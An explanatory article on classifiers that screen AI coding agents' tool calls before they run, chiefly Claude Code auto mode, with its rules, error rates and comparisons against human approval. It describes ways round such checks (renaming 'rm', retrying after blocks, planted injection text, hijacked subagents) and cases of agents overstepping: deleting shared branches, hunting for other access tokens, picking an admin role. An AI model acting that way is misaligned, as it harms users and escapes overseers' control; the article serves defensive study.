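# Classifiers that block an AI agent's tool calls before they run, as a safeguard against harmful cyber actions

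## How a blocking classifier fits into an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. The model only produces text. The software, called a harness, looks in that text for tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format to do things such as run a shell command, fetch a web page or change a file. The harness carries out these requests and returns the results to the model. A blocking classifier is a second model, or a simpler detector, that checks a proposed tool call before the harness runs it and can stop it from running. The aim is to prevent harmful actions, such as a break-in or an irreversible deletion. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered such classifiers for their coding agents.

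### One pass through the loop

Suppose a developer keeps a project in git, a system that tracks versions of code. Over months, the project has accumulated dozens of branches (parallel lines of work), some on her machine and some on a server her colleagues also use. She tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which is a harmless job.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what follows in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools and the developer's message, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. Here it requests a command that lists the branches. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. Now the model proposes a command that deletes from the shared server every branch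 whose name fits a certain pattern. If nothing intervenes, the harness runs that too, appends the server's reply and goes round again, until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. One request from a user can set off hundreds of calls. (OpenAI uses "turn" for the whole journey from request to final message, while Anthropic's documentation for developers uses it for a single pass.)

The deletion example is based on a real incident. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of the classifier in its coding agent, includes the incident among examples adapted from an internal log of agent misbehaviour. The request was vague, the action was destructive, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

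### Where a check can sit

The earliest place for a check is the prompt. "Clean up old branches" would pass any reasonable check there, since nothing is wrong with the request. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build their own agents, describes a choice between making the main model wait for the check and running both at the same time. Running both at once is faster, but the agent may already be at work when the result arrives.

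A detector can also read the model's output as it is generated, in small pieces of text called tokens, and stop a response partway through. This works well for output that is recognizable early, such as a long piece of attack code. It works poorly for the branch deletion, because the danger depends on the last few words of a short command, which specify the server and the branches.

A check on a proposed tool call can examine the complete command before it runs. Developers can build this check in several ways. Anthropic's software offers hooks, which are small programs that run at fixed points in the agent's loop, including just before each tool call. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) instead places a relay between an agent called OpenClaw and the server that runs its model. The relay reads every response and classifies the tool calls in it before OpenClaw can execute them. Some placements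 miss tool calls. In OpenAI's kit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer, so neither would check a delete command from an agent in the middle. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

Checking a tool call's result comes too late to save branches the call has already deleted, but it is more useful for calls that read data. Suppose the agent opens a file to learn which branches are in use, and someone has planted an instruction there to delete them all. A scan of the file's contents can attach a warning before the model reads them, as Anthropic's system does. Post-hoc monitoring, the review of transcripts after the actions in them have run, can draw on the whole session and has no deadline. It cannot prevent the deletion, but it may prompt someone to restore the lost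 branches from a colleague's copy.

Unlike these checks, a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, systems and networks an agent can reach, whatever the agent does within those limits. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends out a customer database over a web connection that its sandbox permits. The branch job has the same weakness, because Git deletes a remote branch with a variant of "push", the command that uploads new work, over the same connection to the same server. A sandbox that lets the agent upload will therefore also let it delete, unless the server blocks the deletion. A sandbox can also cover only some of an agent's tools. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

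### What happens after a flag

If the classifier flags the deletion, the usual default is to refuse the call and let the agent carry on. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. OpenAI's guardrails library behaves similarly unless a developer sets it to halt. This is often the best outcome for the branch job, since the agent can list the candidates and ask which ones to remove. But the agent can also look for another command with the same effect. Anthropic includes an instruction not to work around the block with each refusal. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

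Another response is to ask a person. In OpenAI's guide, the run pauses, saves its state and resumes from the same point once someone has approved or rejected the call. Choosing when to ask is hard, because people who face too many approval prompts stop reading them. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which trains a small model to choose between running a call, asking and refusing, lists grounds for asking: a missing parameter that matters for safety, authority passed on secondhand, an unclear chain of authorization, an irreversible, high-impact effect, or a bulk action on something protected. Deleting a batch of shared branches when the instruction was only to "clean up" meets at least two of these grounds.

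Ending the session is a harsher response that makes sense when a second attempt would be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports a classifier for test environments that looks for models trying to break out or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a human. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) also ends the run at the first block, so the agent cannot replan. With this approach, a single false alarm can waste hours of legitimate work. A milder system may only raise an alert and let the call run, as the "warn" verdict does in Yang's framework.

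The classifier itself can fail. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* fails closed, which means it treats an error, a timeout or a garbled verdict as a block. Other setups fail open. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, when a hook relies on an outside tool server that is not connected, Claude Code records an error and continues execution. If that hook were a developer's only check on deletions, deletions would go unchecked while the server was down.

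### Counting the errors

A classifier can err by letting a dangerous call through or by blocking a harmless one. The counts below are rounded figures calculated from the percentages and sample sizes Anthropic published for its March 2026 tests of its full system.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Harmless calls | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous calls that the classifier lets through, here 9 of 52, or 17%. Recall is the share of dangerous calls that it blocks, or 83%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that it blocks, here 40 of 10,000, or 0.4%. A stricter classifier blocks more of the dangerous calls but also more of the harmless ones.

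With only 52 dangerous cases, the 95% confidence interval for the false-negative rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The table also does not show what share of blocks in ordinary use are correct, because its two rows come from separate collections and that share depends on how rare dangerous calls are. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, 10,000 calls would include ten dangerous ones, and the classifier would stop about eight of them along with some 40 harmless calls. Five blocks in six would then be false alarms, even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. This is a major reason to let an agent continue after a block.

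### Four ways to build the classifier

The simplest classifier is a fixed rule. Anthropic's reference for hooks gives an example that denies any shell command containing "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders without asking, and leaves a plain deletion of one file to the normal permission process. Rules are predictable and fast, and the rule stage in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* takes about 0.1 milliseconds. But they match a command's text, not its meaning. Yang points out that a command can evade a naive pattern by storing "rm" under another name and then calling it by that name. His own framework tries to undo such disguises before it applies its 170 rules. A rule against git's "--delete" option would also miss some deletions, since git deletes a remote branch when a user pushes nothing into it. Rules of this kind also can't determine whether the developer wanted the remote branches deleted.

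A prompted language model is a general-purpose model with written instructions. When used as a blocking classifier, it reads the proposed call with some of its context and returns a verdict. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full arguments of the call, but not the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic also withholds this text from its classifier, so that the agent cannot argue it into a wrong decision. A monitor that does read the chain of thought may catch a bad plan behind a harmless-looking command. Anthropic treats this kind of monitoring as complementary to checking actions, which can catch a harmful command even when the agent has hidden its reasons.

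Prompted models are quick to set up, but they are slow and expensive to run on every call. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, adds that attackers can get past them by splitting a malicious request into innocent-looking steps. With a trained guard model, developers do some of the work in advance by fine-tuning a model, often a small one, on labelled examples until it classifies without long instructions. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* uses a model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 273 examples, for calls that its rules have not already blocked. Each verdict takes about 800 milliseconds, which adds up to four minutes over 300 calls. A guard model also depends on its training examples, and 273 cannot cover much of what an agent may do in a shell.

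A probe works from a language model's activations rather than its text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it runs, and they encode what it is processing. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and raises a flag when the sum passes a threshold. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation, and it can act before the model has finished its output. According to the Forum's report, developers typically have to retrain a probe for every new version of the model, and probes may generalize poorly to novel or complex cases. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have.

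### Where the danger comes from

Anthropic's March 2026 account gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, which the branch job can illustrate. An overeager agent understands the task but goes further than the user would approve, such as by clearing the shared server when she wanted her own machine tidied. An agent making an honest mistake takes a colleague's branch for an abandoned one. Under prompt injection, an agent follows an instruction that somebody planted in a file. A misaligned model deletes the branches in pursuit of its own goal. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, and wrote of misalignment that "we don't currently see this in practice". In September 2026, however, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had not warned it that misalignment "of this severity"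 was present.

The list does not include users who want to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts to use its Claude models for malicious hacking. For an overeager, mistaken, hijacked or misaligned agent, the classifier can compare the call with what the user asked for. When the user is the attacker, that comparison shows no mismatch, because the user asked for the break-in. Developers therefore also use cyber misuse classifiers, which check the user's requests and the model's answers against a policy on prohibited hacking.

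### Why cyber actions are hard to judge

A command that tries a list of common passwords against a company's login page could come from a security tester the company hired to find weak accounts, or from a thief trying to get in. The command and its effect on the server are the same in both cases, and nothing in the command shows whether the company gave permission. The Frontier Model Forum's report calls malicious intent in this field very difficult to detect, and says that effective screening often requires clues about who is acting and what kind of target they have chosen.

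For authorized security work, OpenAI's guide bases the decision on scope instead of intent. Before a sensitive call runs, the check compares its target, action, arguments, calling identity and timing with a written record of what the client has approved. It denies anything outside the record and sends doubtful cases to a person. Scope is far easier to assess than intent, but the check is reliable only if the record is accurate, and the Forum's report warns that people can fabricate credentials and that affiliations change.

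The difficulty is greatest in capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the solver must break into a target to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Developers use these tasks to measure how well their models can hack. The agent is told to attack, and its real attack commands are an exercise only because the target is part of the exercise. If the task is misconfigured, the same commands can reach a stranger's machine. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured capture-the-flag task to its pre-release tests. This task has no solution within the permitted scope, so the agent must either give up or act outside that scope.

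## How Claude Code auto mode judges each call

An attack command doesn't show who has authorized it, so auto mode, the permission system in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, looks for authorization in the user's own messages. Anthropic's launch post of March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents it as a middle path between two older settings. By default, Claude Code asked the user to approve every file write and shell command, while the "dangerously-skip-permissions" flag turned these prompts off. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. In auto mode, a classifier makes the decision instead. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*.

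### Calls that never reach the classifier

Claude Code first checks each call against rules written by the user or their organization. Before the classifier runs, a deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule prompts for approval, and an allow rule lets the call run. These rules match a command's text, so they can miss the same command written another way. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push with an option between the two words.

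Allow rules are a bigger problem, because many developers write very broad ones to avoid prompts. By Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Under those rules, the classifier would never receive the commands that can do the most damage, so Claude Code suspends the broad rules while a session is in auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one for a command that runs a project's tests, stay in force. Even a narrow rule can allow a harmful argument that its author did not foresee, so Anthropic later added a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier, which delays each one.

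Read-only calls and edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because a developer can review them afterwards through version control. Edits to certain protected paths still go to the classifier, including git's internal folder, Claude Code's own settings and shell startup files such as .bashrc. Commands in .bashrc run whenever the user opens a shell, so editing that file is a way to run a command later.

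The classifier judges the remaining calls: most shell commands, web fetches, calls to external tools, file changes outside the project and the launch of subagents (other agents that take over part of a job). If a command would delete a whole home folder or file system, a fixed rule makes Claude Code ask a person through a prompt in the terminal. Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

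### Two stages with one prompt

The classifier is a prompted language model, and in the design Anthropic published in March it works in two stages. In stage 1, it produces a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is "no", the call runs. If it is "yes", the model receives the same prompt in stage 2 with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding, and only this second verdict can block the call.

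Using two stages saves money and time because writing out the reasoning is expensive and most calls never need it. Stage 2 also costs less than a fresh request. Its prompt differs from stage 1's only in the last instruction, so it can reuse nearly all of stage 1's computation on the shared text.

At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whatever model the session used, according to documentation quoted in Willison's blog post *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic, and users can choose another model. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews calls as part of the requests that drive the agent, and Claude Code sends separate classifier requests only for calls outside that review. The March account describes the separate classifier, so some of its details may not apply to the server's version.

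### Rules, exceptions and consent

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with three parts that customers can change: a description of their environment, the block rules and the exceptions. The environment description determines what counts as external. By default, everything counts as external except the folder the agent works in and the servers its repository was connected to when the session started. A company can add its own domains, storage and services in plain English.

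The template requires the classifier to judge a call by its effect. A chain of commands counts as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines what the script would do, which partly makes up for edits going unreviewed.

At launch the prompt contained more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups.

| Group | Examples from March 2026 |
|---|---|
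| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting shared git history with a forced push; mass-deleting cloud storage; sending internal data outside |
| Degrade security posture | Disabling logging; installing keys or scheduled jobs that keep access open; changing the agent's own permissions |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from outside repositories; searching credential stores for usable tokens; sending data to a service the user never named |
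| Bypass review or affect others | Pushing directly to the main branch; deploying to production; changing shared resources or jobs the agent did not create |

A violation can look ordinary. In two cases adapted from Anthropic's incident log, the agent was trying to do what the user wanted. In the first, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began to search configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task. In the second, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's.

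The list of rules has grown considerably since March, and several additions cover things an intruder would also do. According to Anthropic, the classifier now blocks attempts to fetch a cloud machine's own credentials from its metadata address, scan neighbouring containers that the agent did not start, or reach public hosts through a tunnel. It also blocks the agent from launching another autonomous agent without approvals or a sandbox. Anthropic has loosened the rules on pushes, so auto mode now allows them to any branch of the repository in use, including the main one, unless the branch's name marks it as a deployment target or the push breaks another rule, such as the one against forced pushes.

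In the March version, when a call matched a block rule, the classifier checked the exceptions and then what the user had asked for. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the reference for the system's settings, describes a stricter order that begins with "hard-deny" rules, which neither an exception nor the user's consent can override. The built-in hard-deny rule covers data exfiltration, so a user who wants to send code to an untrusted outside service has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The other block rules are soft, meaning that they can be overridden by an explicit request from the user or by an exception, such as the one for installing packages that the project already declares.

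A request must be fairly specific to count as explicit. "Force-push this branch" authorizes a forced push, but "clean up the repo" does not. Neither does "you can force-push", because it does not identify the branch. An approval normally covers only one action. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that the reason for it no longer applies. But the ban exists only as a message in the conversation, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space.

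Some settings weaken these guarantees. One developer's exception can override a soft block set for the whole organization. A customer who writes a new hard-deny list but leaves out the marker that keeps the defaults loses the exfiltration rule. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in the organization's central settings, which is applied before the classifier runs.

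*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much access agent defenses leave open, suggests that auto mode gives the user's messages considerable weight. To test auto mode, the researchers had to instruct the agent to propose particular tool calls, many of them unrelated to its task. Auto mode allowed some calls and blocked others when the instruction was in the system prompt, which the developer supplies, but it allowed every call they presented when the same instruction was in the user's message. This fits a design in which an explicit request counts as consent. It also means that anyone who can write in the user's name can switch off much of the protection.

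### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. It now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that developers keep with a project. Claude Code removes tool results and the rest of the agent's output, including its reasoning and any description attached to a call. Anthropic says this only about the requests that Claude Code itself sends, so it may not apply to reviews on the server.

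The agent might claim in its prose that the user implicitly approved the step earlier, or that the files it wants to delete are its own, and this could mislead the classifier. Comments inside a script presumably still get through the filter, since they are part of the code to be run.

Hostile text usually reaches the agent through tool results. Suppose the agent opens a file with a planted instruction to post the project's .env file, which typically holds passwords and keys, to some web address "for validation". If the agent obeys, the classifier receives the resulting call but not the planted text, so the text cannot mislead it. The call would send secrets to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block it.

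Anthropic gives the classifier user messages and tool calls as a compromise, after testing other inputs on its set of overeager actions. The classifier did worse when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that the extra text makes a transcript harder to follow and lets the agent's account influence the verdict. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

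The drawback is that the classifier often cannot determine where something came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a query result or made it up, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. Similarly, when a command deletes a folder whose path is stored in a variable, and nothing in the conversation visible to the classifier sets that variable, the classifier has no way to identify the folder. It blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it. The classifier also cannot use any warning signs in the agent's reasoning.

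Several changes since March give the classifier some of the missing facts without showing it raw tool results. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as "git reset --hard", Claude Code runs "git status" itself and tells the classifier whether there is any uncommitted work. Developers can also write a hook that attaches a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read.

Another change, as Anthropic describes it, is that the classifier checks whether the destination of a push or a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a repository) is public, private or trusted. A push that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another. This check is more limited in requests sent by Claude Code itself. The classifier treats a repository as private unless its address and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains readable evidence. If the agent looks up the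 repository's status and learns that it is public, the user would have to mention this, because the classifier does not receive tool results.

Adding CLAUDE.md to the classifier's input creates a risk because a hostile repository can contain a CLAUDE.md file, and its text reaches both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic does not let the classifier read auto mode settings stored in a repository, because a hostile repository could then supply its own exceptions.

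### Injected text and subagents

Hiding tool results from the classifier does not protect the agent, which still has to read them. Anthropic therefore runs a separate detector on its servers that scans file contents, web pages, shell output and external tool responses before the agent receives them. Anthropic calls the detector a probe but did not specify in its March account whether it works from activations. If a result looks like an attempt at prompt injection, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request.

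An attacker therefore has to get past the probe, take over the agent and then produce a call that the classifier rates as both safe and in line with the user's wishes. Anthropic argues that beating both layers is much harder than beating either one, since the second never receives the text that got past the first. The argument works best for calls that look wrong on their own, such as one that sends secrets to a strange address. It works less well for an injected instruction to add a subtle flaw to the project's source code, because ordinary edits inside the project skip the classifier and the danger arises only when somebody runs or ships the code.

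When the main agent starts a subagent, it assigns the task in a message that takes the place of the user's, so a task the main agent invented would look fully authorized. To prevent this, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's real messages. Each of the subagent's calls then goes through the same sequence of checks as calls in the main session. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and final report, in case something it read has hijacked it. If the classifier flags a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report but puts a security warning at the top, so this last check depends on the main agent taking the warning seriously.

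### After a block

A refusal usually includes the rule the call broke, and the agent then looks for a safer route. A mistaken block typically leads to one retry, and the agent may still finish the job after a correct one. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the call because the role went far beyond the request. Anthropic says that in this case and two others it reports, Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user.

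An agent that can keep trying may eventually find a harmful call that the classifier allows. Claude Code returns to manual approval after 3 consecutive denials, or 20 in total, to catch an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. Users cannot change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the call in question.

This safeguard has become weaker in runs without a user present. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit, because there was no one to ask. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. The classifier still checks each new attempt, which gives some protection. But if each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the miss rate in Anthropic's March test, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The true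 figure is probably lower because real attempts are not independent, and a rule that catches one version of an action will often catch the next. An agent that varies its method would come closer to 43%.

The classifier sometimes fails to give a verdict. According to Anthropic, the action does not run if the classifier's model is unavailable or its reply is garbled. If the conversation is too long to check and Claude Code cannot shorten it, an interactive session falls back to an ordinary approval prompt. A separate safety filter can also block the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then denies the action, tells the agent that the denial is not a judgment on the action, and does not count it towards the limits.

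### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of tool calls. The first was 10,000 real calls from its employees' use of Claude Code, which it used to measure false positives. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. The third was 1,000 data exfiltration attempts that Anthropic generated, many of them disguised, such as pushes to untrusted servers and passwords hidden in web addresses. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

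| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% (850) | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 1.8% (18) |
| Both stages | 0.4% (40) | 17% (about 9) | 5.7% (57) |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, stage 1 flags 850. Stage 2 clears 810 of those, leaving 40 blocked. Stage 1 alone would block roughly one harmless call in twelve, which would make long jobs tedious.

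The second stage also clears calls that it should have blocked. It released about 39 exfiltration attempts that stage 1 had caught, and five or six overeager actions. On both sets, more than half of the final misses therefore come from the stage that reasons before it answers. (The 6.6% for stage 1 does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

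Anthropic's explanation of the misses fits this pattern. In most of those it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a forced push or a deletion, but wrongly accepted something in the conversation as consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the classifier took this to cover a forced push that the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission. A model that reasons at length has more opportunity to find something it can mistake for consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every change it tried made the classifier worse overall.

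The current documentation addresses these errors by requiring the user to name the specific target and limiting each approval to one action. It is unclear whether these newer rules have lowered the 17%, because the tests Anthropic published in August used different data.

The 17% figure is uncertain, since 52 cases leave a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. All the cases come from sessions in which a person or a later review noticed the problem, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also seems to have used the same set to tune stage 1 and to choose what the classifier reads, which would tend to make the result better than it would be on new cases. The false-positive rate comes from one company's engineers, and a business that has not yet described its own servers and storage to the classifier will probably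 see more needless blocks.

The lower miss rate on exfiltration is statistically more reliable because the set is much larger, but Anthropic wrote those cases for the test. They are also simpler, because users seldom say anything that could be taken as permission to send passwords to a stranger, so the classifier has less chance to make its most common mistake.

Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, since the classifier stops about five in six overeager actions. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt carefully, and it advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

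### How much access auto mode leaves open

Anthropic's tests cover actions that an agent attempted or that someone wrote as an attack. Sharma and colleagues tested what else auto mode would allow. They took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office software. For each task, they generated tool calls that the task did not need and recorded whether auto mode would let them run. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Auto mode allowed the correct update and blocked versions that would have set the payment to 0 or 0.01.

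The main measure is the share of unneeded calls that a defense allows, weighted by harm. The weights are 1 for a reversible read, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action on the user's own things, and 27 for an irreversible action on other people or on money. Scores range from 0, if the defense blocks every unneeded call, to 1, if it allows them all. With Sonnet 5 making the decisions, auto mode scored 0.30, while four defenses from academic research scored between 0.08 and 0.11. A list of the tools each task requires, with no limit on how the agent uses them, scored 0.36.

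Auto mode refused between 1.3% and 2.5% of the calls that a task was entitled to make, while the other four systems refused between 5% and 32%. The share of tasks completed fell by 3.4 percentage points with auto mode on. Keeping disruption this low does not seem to require leaving as much open as auto mode does. Progent, an academic system that writes a list of permitted calls for each task and updates it along the way, did not reduce the share of tasks completed and left about a third as much open, although it ran with a different agent model.

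The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode. Its rules are written for software development and it blocks what looks dangerous, but the study also counts an unnecessary check of a bank balance as a failure. The researchers could score only calls that the agent agreed to make, and they presented each one without the calls that would normally precede it. Harmless reads do not explain the result, however, because auto mode's score fell only to 0.28 when the researchers tripled the weight of the most harmful category. Auto mode would also have allowed every call needed for 74 of the 581 benchmark attacks it faced, so only the agent's own refusal to follow the injected instructions would have stopped them.

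## Auto mode compared with human approval

A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions may be good enough, depending on what it replaces. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, it was thinking of users who approve most permission prompts. It tested whether auto mode is at least as safe as the average such user, and reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure.

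### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving prompts without reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, the rate was 97%. The two figures may cover different groups of users, so the rise may not be a trend.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous. The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence. In June 2026, about half of command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses all checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

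Users are much less compliant when Claude presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. The comparison is loose because people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the high rejection rate is consistent with a survey of 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said that it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

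A user who clicks "don't ask again" out of fatigue turns one approval into a standing rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely practitioners scrutinize a request depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

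### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if approved. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

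The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, so both blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
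| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked a smaller share of the commands the classifier missed (6 of 116, or 5%) than of those it caught (137 of 937, or 15%), presumably because some commands were harder for both.

This calculation assumes that people would pay the same attention in both arrangements. A person who saw only a handful of doubtful calls a day might read them properly, but the study did not test that. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat, which suggests that fatigue made testers worse at catching them. But fatigue can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early in a session. Either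 they were not reading from the start, or they did not recognize the danger, or they did not care what happened to a test environment.

The last possibility is the main reason to doubt that the testers represent real developers. They were not working in their own codebases and had nothing of their own to lose. It is also a little unclear who they were. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison calls them paid developers.

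In the survey of 203 agent users, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Higher stakes did not seem to make respondents more careful. The 65 who work on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action. Respondents who knew of a past security incident were also more likely to say they often skip close review of some type of action (70%, against 43% of those who did not).

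These are self-reports, though, and they look milder than the testers' behaviour. For any single type of action, only 21% to 36% of respondents said they often approve without a close look. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that overstepped the agent's authority. This result agrees with the first experiment's, but again the work was not the participants' own.

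Real developers also know things the testers didn't. A developer who sees a command to delete a branch may remember that a colleague is still using it. The study gave this kind of knowledge little chance to matter, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them. The planted commands were probably also easier for the classifier to catch. Its usual mistake is to treat something the user said as consent, and a command swapped into an unrelated session is unlikely to follow such a remark.

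Anthropic reported how many dangerous commands auto mode and the human testers each blocked, but not how many harmless ones they refused in the same sessions. The study therefore does not show whether auto mode's higher block rate came with more refusals of harmless commands. Still, the gap is so wide that real developers would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to close it, as some surely are. The study supports using a classifier in place of people who approve commands out of habit, but it offers little evidence for replacing those who read each command carefully.

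### Harm in real sessions

For its second comparison, Anthropic used real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and separately from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

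Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are hard to interpret because each is a share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 sessions go seriously wrong in both modes. If the pipeline flags 80 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 208 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, including the 5 bad ones each time, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. Something like this could happen if the pipeline flags sessions for dangerous attempts, because it could then flag sessions in which the classifier blocked the attempt and no harm resulted. The flag rates for each mode would show whether this happened,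 but Anthropic did not publish them.

Users had also chosen their own modes, as auto mode was not yet the default. People who switched to it early may do different work or give clearer instructions. But the comparison could also understate auto mode's advantage, because agents in auto mode work longer without interruption and each session has more chances to go wrong. Many users had broad allow rules, so some of the harmful commands in "manual" sessions may have run without a prompt. If so, the figures still describe how people use manual mode, but they are a weaker measure of how well people review commands.

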